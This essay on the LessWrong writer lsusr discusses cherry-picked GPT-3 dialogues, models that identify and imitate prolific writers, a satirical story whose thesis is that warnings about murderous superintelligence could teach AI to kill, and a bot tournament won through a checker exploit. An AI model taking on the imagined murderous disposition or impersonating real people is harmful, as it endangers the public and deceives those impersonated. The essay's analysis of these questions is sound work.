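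In general, picking one of n answers adds at most log₂(n) bits. Suppose lsusr drew six answers for every turn. Each choice would add at most log₂(6), or about 2.6 bits, and twenty such choices would add at most about 52. (If he always took his favorite of the six, the average would be lower, at about 1.4 bits a turn.)

Choosing with 52 bits of information is as selective as picking one whole conversation out of almost four quadrillion, although the author has to read only 120 answers because he chooses at every step. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so 52 bits is also about what a person contributes by typing one short sentence. GPT-3 wrote nearly all of the words, but a small amount of choosing in the right places can make them look much more intelligent.

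The figure leaves out the help that lsusr considered most important. A new prompt can add any amount of information, since an author could put most of the answer in it. His half of the conversation, which was much longer than one sentence, also steered the model.

### Telling Elon Musk that he isn't real

lsusr's other well-known simulation is "Simulated Elon Musk Lives in a Simulation". Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the podcast Clearer Thinking, included a reading of it in an episode about GPT-3 on October 1, 2021. As Greenberg (2021), in *An interview with an A.I. (with GPT-3 and Jeremy Nixon)*, told listeners, people who show off GPT-3 often don't say how many times they tried. His rule for his own interview with the model was to take the better of two answers, and he owned up to one or two slips. His producer said that lsusr had drawn about five additional answers for each reply, and gave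 this as the reason why the Musk segment was better.

Greenberg's GPT-3 proposes death as a topic, ties it to the meaning of life and then repeatedly says it doesn't know what that is, apart from one joke about 42. By contrast, lsusr's simulated Musk stays on the subject and has a character. This isn't a controlled comparison, though, because the two men wrote different prompts and lsusr prompted his model to play a famous person.

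The dialogue starts with Musk arguing that everyone probably lives in a simulation. He says games have gone from Pong to photorealistic worlds with millions of players in forty years, and if progress continues at all, they will become indistinguishable from reality, so the chance that this is the one real world is one in billions. The real Musk has made this argument for years. Karpf's *On Elon Musk and NPCs* dates it to 2016, and the speech in the dialogue is almost word for word what Musk said at a conference that year. The speech isn't evidence that GPT-3 could reason like Musk, whether the model had memorized it or lsusr put it in the prompt.

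The later replies are better evidence. lsusr tells Musk that the chance he isn't in a simulation is zero, because lsusr is simulating him, and proves it by changing the color of the sky. Musk has to lie down, then sensibly asks who lsusr is if he's neither an alien nor God, and whether there was a singularity. lsusr says there was no AI singularity, and Musk asks how he then explains the Big Bang. lsusr replies that Musk's universe doesn't run on physics. A text autocompleter implies it, and Musk exists the way Mordor exists in *The Lord of the Rings*.

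Musk protests that lsusr is being cavalier. lsusr answers that nobody in Musk's universe has qualia, the felt qualities of experience, so none of them matter morally. Musk insists that he has a mind and feels things. He asks whether he is just a thing, like a dog or an insect. He leaves the chat after lsusr tells him that he is less than that, since dogs and insects are real.

### Can anybody wrong a simulated person?

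In June 2022 one reader objected to how lsusr had treated the simulated Elon Musk. "That version of Elon was a person, he just wasn't a human person," the reader wrote. The reader considered him a tiny person, made of a couple of dozen steps of computation in which the model's picture of Musk briefly had a voice. The reader later said they wanted to create a "Rescue Simulation" for him, and appealed to Kant's rule against treating any person purely as a means.

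Another reader thought it bad to abuse anything that can show distress like this, more or less regardless of whether it is conscious, because people have only one chance to show how they treat digital minds while those minds are helpless. But the same reader was puzzled about what would have been different if lsusr had made up the whole dialogue, since novelists torment their characters all the time. Musk's defender answered that lsusr couldn't have made it up and that two minds must have been at work, because the dialogue casts lsusr as a heartless villain and writers are usually too fond of themselves to do that on purpose.

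That is a weak argument. Plenty of writers have made themselves look awful for a laugh, and lsusr wrote the cruel lines himself.

His own argument isn't much better. He is right that anyone can say "I am a person". GPT-3 learned from people who talk about their feelings, so it would produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything. It also told Greenberg that it didn't know of any human emotions, and its reports about itself depended heavily on which character the prompt called for. Such unreliable reports aren't evidence either way, but lsusr claims to know for a fact that Musk isn't a person. His only support is a mention of the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he doesn't understand. Philosophers still disagree about what it proves.

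A more careful argument for concern would be based on the model's internal processing. A system might predict a suffering person's next words more easily if it carried out some of the same processing that makes suffering bad. If so, a fictional speaker could matter morally while the model is producing the speech. The dialogue gives no evidence about whether GPT-3 carried out such processing.

The selection also makes it harder to say who the victim would be. lsusr generated about six answers for each of Musk's replies and published only one. If the Musk who protested was a person, then presumably the Musks in the discarded answers were too, and some of them may have taken the news calmly.

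### Wei Dai's warning

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime LessWrong writer, posted a public service announcement under the Yudkowsky interview. He warned that people who leave too much writing on the Internet will let strangers simulate them, "for benign or nefarious purposes", and said it was already too late for some. He added that perhaps he had never written the comment, and somebody had just asked an AI how Wei Dai would have replied.

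Readers immediately tried simulating Wei Dai. One reported that the simulated Wei Dai had deleted his comment. Another gave GPT-3 the end of lsusr's post followed by Wei Dai's name, and got "[deleted]". lsusr later joked that simulated lsusrs must outnumber the original by now, and that many of them believe they are the real one.

The practical danger is that models can both recognize a writer and imitate one. They were good at recognizing prolific writers quite early. In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, the pseudonymous AI researcher janus describes showing comments from a forum thread to the base version of GPT-4, before it was trained as an assistant. The model assigned a probability of about 92% to the right name for a comment by Gwern, a well-known essayist, and about 6% for one by Beth Barnes, who founded METR. Jacob Pfau, another researcher, replied that Gwern was an easy case,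 with more than 11,000 comments on LessWrong. Pfau had tested GPT-3 on new tweets from accounts with over 10,000 followers. After a rough correction for tweets that gave away their author's name or organization, the right author was among the model's top three guesses about 10% of the time, which is impressive given the number of possible authors. Someone with little public writing is harder to recognize, as Wei Dai's warning implies.

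In December 2025, lsusr ran a contest to see whether other humans could pass for him in writing, so the rules in *$500 Write like lsusr competition* restricted the use of AI, mostly on an honor system. Readers bet on whether he had written each entry. *$500 Write like lsusr competition results*, published in January 2026, reported that his own entry, "Human Values", finished at 23%, while an imitation by a reader called abstractapplic finished at 48%. lsusr congratulated abstractapplic on copying his writing process as well as his writing. The rules explicitly allowed people to manipulate the betting, so the percentages don't reliably measure what readers believed.

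One contestant asked ChatGPT to judge an entry, and it gave the entry 8.5 out of 10 for consistency with lsusr's style. The bettors gave the same entry 3%. This is a single case, but it suggests that a chatbot's opinion is a poor test of whether an imitation will fool people who know the writer.

The contest mostly shows that a determined fan can write a convincing imitation of lsusr. AI lets people who aren't fans do the same with little effort. Current models stay in character far longer than GPT-3 did, so a forger no longer needs lsusr's patience with bad answers.

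### Opponents who can answer back

lsusr has also written dialogues in which he invents both speakers. *Effective Evil's AI Misalignment Plan* is a comic one about an organization that does harm as methodically as effective altruists try to do good. Doctor Susan Connor notices that it employs nobody to work on alignment. Instead it gives money to political groups that campaign against AI killing everyone. She asks her boss, Douglas Morbus, why an organization that wants to kill everyone would do that.

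Morbus answers Connor with questions. He gets her to recite the usual case that an unaligned superintelligence will kill everyone, and then asks what the campaigners do. She says they write stories and essays about why a superintelligence will inevitably behave this way. He asks what happens when somebody trains a superintelligent language model on those stories and essays. Connor is horrified, then awed, and mouths the word "infohazard", meaning information that does harm by spreading.

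The story's thesis, which no character quite states, is that warnings about murderous AI could teach AI to be murderous. This is a clever use of the Socratic method, because readers reach the conclusion themselves and may feel they discovered it. The same argument would apply to Bayeswatch. The best objection came from a reader who pointed out that models absorb all kinds of writing, including humanistic philosophy that encourages the opposite. Developers also turn a model into an agent deliberately, and try to align it with instructions, a written constitution or specially made training data. Connor could have raised these objections in the story but doesn't.

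Another reader added a scene in which Morbus turns out to be a double agent who has been saving humanity. The scene fits the story, since a good person might also pay for safety campaigns. When lsusr replied to one reader's claims, he declined to affirm or deny them, because an author's definite statements in the comments can become part of the story. That's reasonable for fiction, but it meant he never had to defend the thesis. To test it, someone has to train similar models with and without the gloomy writing and compare how they behave.

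lsusr also argues with real people. On his LessWrong profile he invites readers to hold dialogues with him, and in one of these he and Ravid hold a Socratic dialogue about how to hold one. He argues that questions expose faulty reasoning better than criticism does. He says people deny that they tend to err in some direction if you tell them so, but correct the error if you ask leading questions until they notice themselves talking nonsense.

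Yoav Ravid starts by saying Socratic questions are meant to sow doubt, and lsusr adds that underconfident people need the reverse. lsusr then gets Ravid to explain that outside input matters because there are directions your mind doesn't go in, without your knowing it. lsusr claims that Ravid has such a gap himself, in that he fails to think of the opposite when somebody praises one side of a thing. Ravid disagrees because he thinks he often considers reversing advice.

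lsusr replies with a story about tutoring physics. Students would assure him that they could do a problem, pick up a pencil and freeze. Rationality has no such easy test, and people notice the times they reverse a piece of advice but not the times they fail to. So Ravid would feel good at it either way. Ravid has an answer to this as well: if he hears about as much advice as other people and reverses more of it, then he also reverses a larger share. His answer isn't watertight, because he can't see how often other people quietly reverse advice in their heads. But lsusr hadn't shown that Ravid had the flaw, and he had already backed down, saying that he was only using it as an example. There is a general weakness in his method here too. A skilled questioner can trick people into talking nonsense even when their original belief was sound.

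Ravid's remark about blind spots explains why a simulated opponent is a poor substitute for a real one. Connor can only raise points that lsusr thinks of. GPT-3 surprised lsusr with the scaffolding metaphor, so it was useful for finding ideas. But he threw away the answers that seemed wrong to him, and an answer that exposes a blind spot will often seem wrong to the person who has it. The simulated Yudkowsky's agreement is therefore almost no evidence that the real one would agree, or that lsusr was right. When lsusr told Ravid that he could see a pattern in his thinking but had trouble putting it into words, Ravid joked that Socrates would have taken this to mean that lsusr didn't really know it. If GPT-3 had given that reply, lsusr could have asked for another.

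## What was the Darwin Game, and what did it show about competing programs?

In the fall of 2020, lsusr ran a tournament on LessWrong called the Darwin Game. The players were computer programs, or bots, that met in pairs, scored points and multiplied according to their scores. Other people designed most of the bots, so lsusr couldn't discard moves he disliked. If entrants couldn't program, they described a bot in words and he wrote it for them.

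He took the idea from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had written in 2017 about playing the game in a college class. A classmate named David had organized a group whose bots would recognize one another by opening with 2, 0, 2 and attack everyone else. David and two others then entered bots that sent the signal but also cooperated with outsiders. Their bots prospered, while those of the loyal members died out. lsusr linked to this story in his announcement, so entrants could read about the betrayal beforehand.

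### Splitting five points

The announcement, *The Darwin Game* (2020), sets out the rules. Every bot starts with 100 copies, and the copies meet in random pairs for at least 100 turns. On each turn, both bots simultaneously choose a whole number from 0 to 5. Each bot scores its own number if the two add up to 5 or less; otherwise, neither scores. At the end of the round, a bot's share of all the points becomes its share of the next round's population.

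Greedy bots do well in this game only when enough of the other bots are modest. Suppose half the population is greedy and always plays 3, while the other half is modest and always plays 2. The greedy bots get 3 points from modest opponents and nothing from each other, for an average of 1.5, while the modest bots always get 2. The greedy bots' share of the population therefore falls to 1.5/3.5, or about 43%, in the next round. In general, if a fraction p of the population is greedy, greedy bots average 3(1 − p) points. That equals 2 when p is one third, so the population settles at one third greedy bots.

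Two bots that recognize each other can do better by taking turns, with one playing 3 while the other plays 2, so that they share all 5 points and average 2.5 each. To settle which bot plays 3 first, both can choose randomly between 2 and 3 until their choices differ. Each round wastes 1 point when both play 2 and 5 points when both play 3. If each plays 2 with probability q, the expected total waste is (q² + 5(1 − q)²) / (2q(1 − q)). It is lowest, at about 2.24 points, when q is about 0.69. MeasureBot, one of the strongest entries, used 0.69.

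lsusr made some important changes to Mowshowitz's rules. Bots knew which round it was and could read their opponents' source code. A bot that met its own copy automatically got 2.5 points a turn. This last change reverses the example above: in an even split, the greedy bots now average 2.75 and the modest ones 2.25. The greedy bots stay half a point ahead whatever the mix, so they take over completely.

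Before the game, Mowshowitz objected that anyone who got a big early lead might just win. lsusr explained that he had promised to write bots for non-programmers and didn't want to program a lot of amateur recognition codes. He also thought rewarding early aggression was good game design.

### An alliance that read its members' code

An entrant called Vanilla_cabs realized that access to source code might prevent a betrayal like David's. Everyone in a new alliance would submit the same program, CloneBot, which would compare an opponent's code with its own before choosing a move. If the code matched, the opponent would behave as promised. The clones could use the lengths of their programs and whether the round number was odd or even to determine which clone took the first 3, without wasting a turn.

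But if the programs had been completely identical, no member could have beaten the others. Vanilla_cabs therefore left a section for each member to fill in, to be used in a free-for-all starting in round 90. The check looked only at whether the lines in that section were properly indented. A traitor could therefore put different code there, but would need a way to run it before round 90.

Measure, who wrote MeasureBot, called the alliance "a straightforward example of a bad equilibrium" because everyone would prefer that it didn't exist, but once it did, each person would be better off joining. Measure also asked the members how surprised they would be if somebody got around the check, or pledged to join and then didn't submit a clone. Vanilla_cabs answered that the rules allowed coordination and that others might be forming alliances in secret.

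The members didn't trust one another much either. Vanilla_cabs left a hole in an early version of the code to see who would report it. Two members, Taleuntum and philh, found ways to exploit it and kept quiet. "I don't see anything I want to flag," philh wrote, which was technically true. Only Lanrian reported it, but Vanilla_cabs remained suspicious of Lanrian because of an unrelated suggestion that turned out to be honest. Two other members' bots contained a secret pact that would take effect after round 90.

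Ten people pledged to join. Eight submitted loyal clones, one submitted nothing, and one, Multicore, submitted a fake.

Multicore had spent more than eight hours trying to beat the check. The solution was an obscure character called a group separator, which the checker treated as a line break but the programming language, Python, did not. Multicore put these characters in place of the line breaks after the start of a comment, a note for human readers that Python skips. The checker found all the approved lines of CloneBot, but Python skipped the text as one long comment and ran Multicore's own strategy.

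Vanilla_cabs was right that identical code behaves identically, but the checker and the computer also have to interpret the code the same way. Several capable programmers in the alliance looked for holes, some for selfish reasons, and they all missed this one. philh had given only a 5% chance that a clone would manage to misbehave, and later called that estimate embarrassing.

### How the traitor won

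The official game had 54 bots. lsusr supplied 21 "silly" ones, such as a bot that always played 0, and entrants supplied the other 33. Two of those 33 came from people whom Multicore, another entrant, had recruited to submit bots that would give points to Multicore's own.

MeasureBot led for the first 20 rounds. It carried the only malware used in the tournament, which lsusr described in his report on the opening rounds of *The Darwin Game*. Zack M. Davis had entered AbstractSpyTreeBot, which predicted its opponents' moves by running their code. When it ran MeasureBot's code, that code replaced the function that chose AbstractSpyTreeBot's moves with one that always returned 0, so MeasureBot could play 5 every turn. The malware worked against only one opponent out of 54, however, and a reader thought MeasureBot's success against the silly bots mattered more.

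Multicore's EarlyBirdMimicBot took the lead between rounds 21 and 40. Under the alliance's plan, the clones became greedier toward outsiders from round 10 on, which helped the mimic. If half the population were clones and the other half were outsiders who refused to back down, a clone would get 2.5 points a turn from other clones and nothing from outsiders, for an average of 1.25. An outsider would also average 1.25, while a mimic that cooperated with both groups would average 2.5. The real game was less extreme, but the clones were still lowering the outsiders' scores and their own while the mimic cooperated with everybody.

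All eight loyal clones died out between rounds 43 and 49, so their free-for-all never took place. Vanilla_cabs took some comfort in thinking that the alliance had probably been important to Multicore's victory, which another reader compared to an antelope's ghost being pleased that the lion was eating well.

Once nearly all the remaining bots were cooperating, the biggest population had the advantage, as Mowshowitz pointed out in a comment on the concluding post of *The Darwin Game*. A bot loses a few points while coordinating with a different bot but none when it meets its own copy. Suppose the loss is 1 point out of 250. A bot with 60% of the population meets different bots 40% of the time and loses an average of 0.4 points per pairing, while its rival, with the other 40%, loses 0.6. The advantage is less than a tenth of a percent per round, but it compounds, and the last rival died out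 in round 1,208.

That rival was a very simple bot by an entrant called Insub. It opened with 2 and copied its opponent's last move whenever the two bots' last moves added up to 5. Otherwise it chose with equal probability between the higher of those two moves and 5 minus that number. Mowshowitz came third with a bot he had described in words, after lsusr rejected two versions as too complicated.

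lsusr's results table describes the winner as a "Superintelligence". Multicore was more modest. The bot could simulate its opponents, and lsusr had suspected that this was useful, but Multicore had been so afraid of malware that it simulated only the two bots submitted to help it. Multicore concluded that it hadn't needed simulation at all.

Other entrants also had reasons to avoid simulation. lsusr disqualified any bot that crashed while running somebody else's code, and he guaranteed a place only to bots that could make 100 moves in 0.05 seconds. He had calculated that at five seconds a move, a tournament with just ten bots could take more than four years. Taleuntum had also falsely claimed to the alliance to have already submitted a bot that crashed simulators. Another member later said they might have entered a simulator if they hadn't believed this.

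lsusr joked that nobody had built a simulator killer because building one is more work than not building one. philh replied that incomprehensibot, philh's entry, was meant to be exactly that, though only after the clones' truce ended. It died in round 45.

### The same bots, different winners

lsusr had to run the tournament three times because of his own mistakes, which made the results much more informative.

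| Run | What was different | What happened to the loyal clones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "Mutant Game" | Two bugs gave the bots false information | They and the mimic outlived everyone else | Taleuntum's clone won |
| The unofficial rerun | lsusr forgot to include AbstractSpyTreeBot | All died by round 60 | Four bots, including the mimic, were left at round 500 |
| The official game | Nothing | All died by round 49 | The mimic won |

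As lsusr explained in *The Mutant Game*, the bugs gave each bot its own last move in place of its opponent's and kept the round number at 0. This put bots that relied on their opponents' moves to coordinate at a disadvantage. The clones recognized each other from source code, so they still shared all 500 points in a 100-turn pairing, split 300 to 200. Since the round number never changed, they also never became greedier or ended their truce. They grew from about 15% of the population to more than half by round 10, and by round 46 every bot outside the alliance had been eliminated, according to the next report on *The Mutant Game*.

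lsusr drew a playful lesson from this. Evolution is unintelligent, he wrote, and his bugs had removed the intelligence from the bots' design, so the more bugs he added, the more lifelike the simulation became. He has a point, because selection went on working after the entrants' plans had stopped making sense. But the bugs also gave an advantage to bots that didn't depend on the broken information, which has more to do with his software than with evolution.

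The other two runs differed by only one bot, but their results were very different. Insub's bot died in round 254 of the unofficial rerun but came second in the official game. *The Darwin Game*'s report on the rerun listed a bot by Liam Goddard among the four survivors, but that bot died in round 172 of the official game. Before the official game, Multicore had expected MeasureBot to benefit from feeding on AbstractSpyTreeBot. However, MeasureBot died in round 436 with AbstractSpyTreeBot in the game and lasted to round 500 without it.

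It's hard to know how much of this was due to the additional bot and how much to luck, because lsusr reported only one run of each version and many of the bots made random choices. It would have been good to test Mowshowitz's suggestions of repeating the game several times, removing the silly bots, and changing the number of turns from 100 to 101.

Small changes in the starting population may also decide which bots survive. Mowshowitz explained in *The Darwin Pregame* (2017) that a bot which gives in to attackers can do well early on, but keeps alive the attackers that will beat it later. One of his readers calculated what would happen to an alliance like David's in a simplified population. With 28% alliance members, 31% cooperators who give in and 41% who fight back, the alliance wipes out everyone else. If one percentage point moves from the cooperators who give in to those who fight back,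 the alliance dies instead. In a field of 54, each bot starts with nearly 2% of the population, so one person's decision to enter could change the winner.

For these reasons, the tournament provides little evidence about whether alliances or betrayals generally work. Traitors did better than loyal members in both Mowshowitz's class and lsusr's official game, but Taleuntum's loyal clone beat the mimic in the Mutant Game. The tournament provides much stronger evidence about security, because Multicore's trick fooled the clones in all three runs and didn't depend on luck or on who else had entered.

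### Species instead of programs

In the 2021 game, each entrant could design up to ten species and place them in connected habitats, including an ocean, a desert and a rainforest. A species won by surviving. Its designer could give it weapons, armor, speed, venom, antivenom or the ability to eat certain plants, but each addition made the animals bigger and slowed their reproduction. Animals met in random pairs, and if one could overpower and outrun the other, it ate the other. Otherwise, both looked for plants.

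lsusr's examples showed how much a species could depend on its neighbors. When he put cats and mice together, the cats ate all the mice and then starved. When he added songbirds, which were too fast for the cats, all three survived. The cats kept down the mice, which would otherwise have outcompeted the birds, and the birds kept down the cats by taking up meetings that might have produced a meal. Then Multicore found major bugs in the code behind the examples, and lsusr warned that the real game might be very different.

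Other entrants found more bugs, including one that made it hard for plant eaters to colonize an empty habitat. lsusr also changed the rules while people were still designing their species. A reader had noticed that every species started with the same total energy, so a tiny seed eater would begin with almost 1,000 animals and a large species with 50. In response, lsusr made meat more nourishing so that even a tiny animal was worth eating.

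The survivors included what entrants called a "minimal invincible", a plant eater with just enough defenses that nothing could eat it. One entrant had predicted this from simulations in which predators ate everything they could and starved, and then the smallest of the inedible plant eaters crowded out the rest. Another entrant found that invincibles were almost the only survivors among 5,000 species, but that the results varied much more among 500.

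Before the game, an entrant who had spent a long time writing a fast simulator and testing designs let their eight-year-old daughter try. She didn't really understand the rules and needed help with a few obvious mistakes. Her species did better than all the others on its first run.
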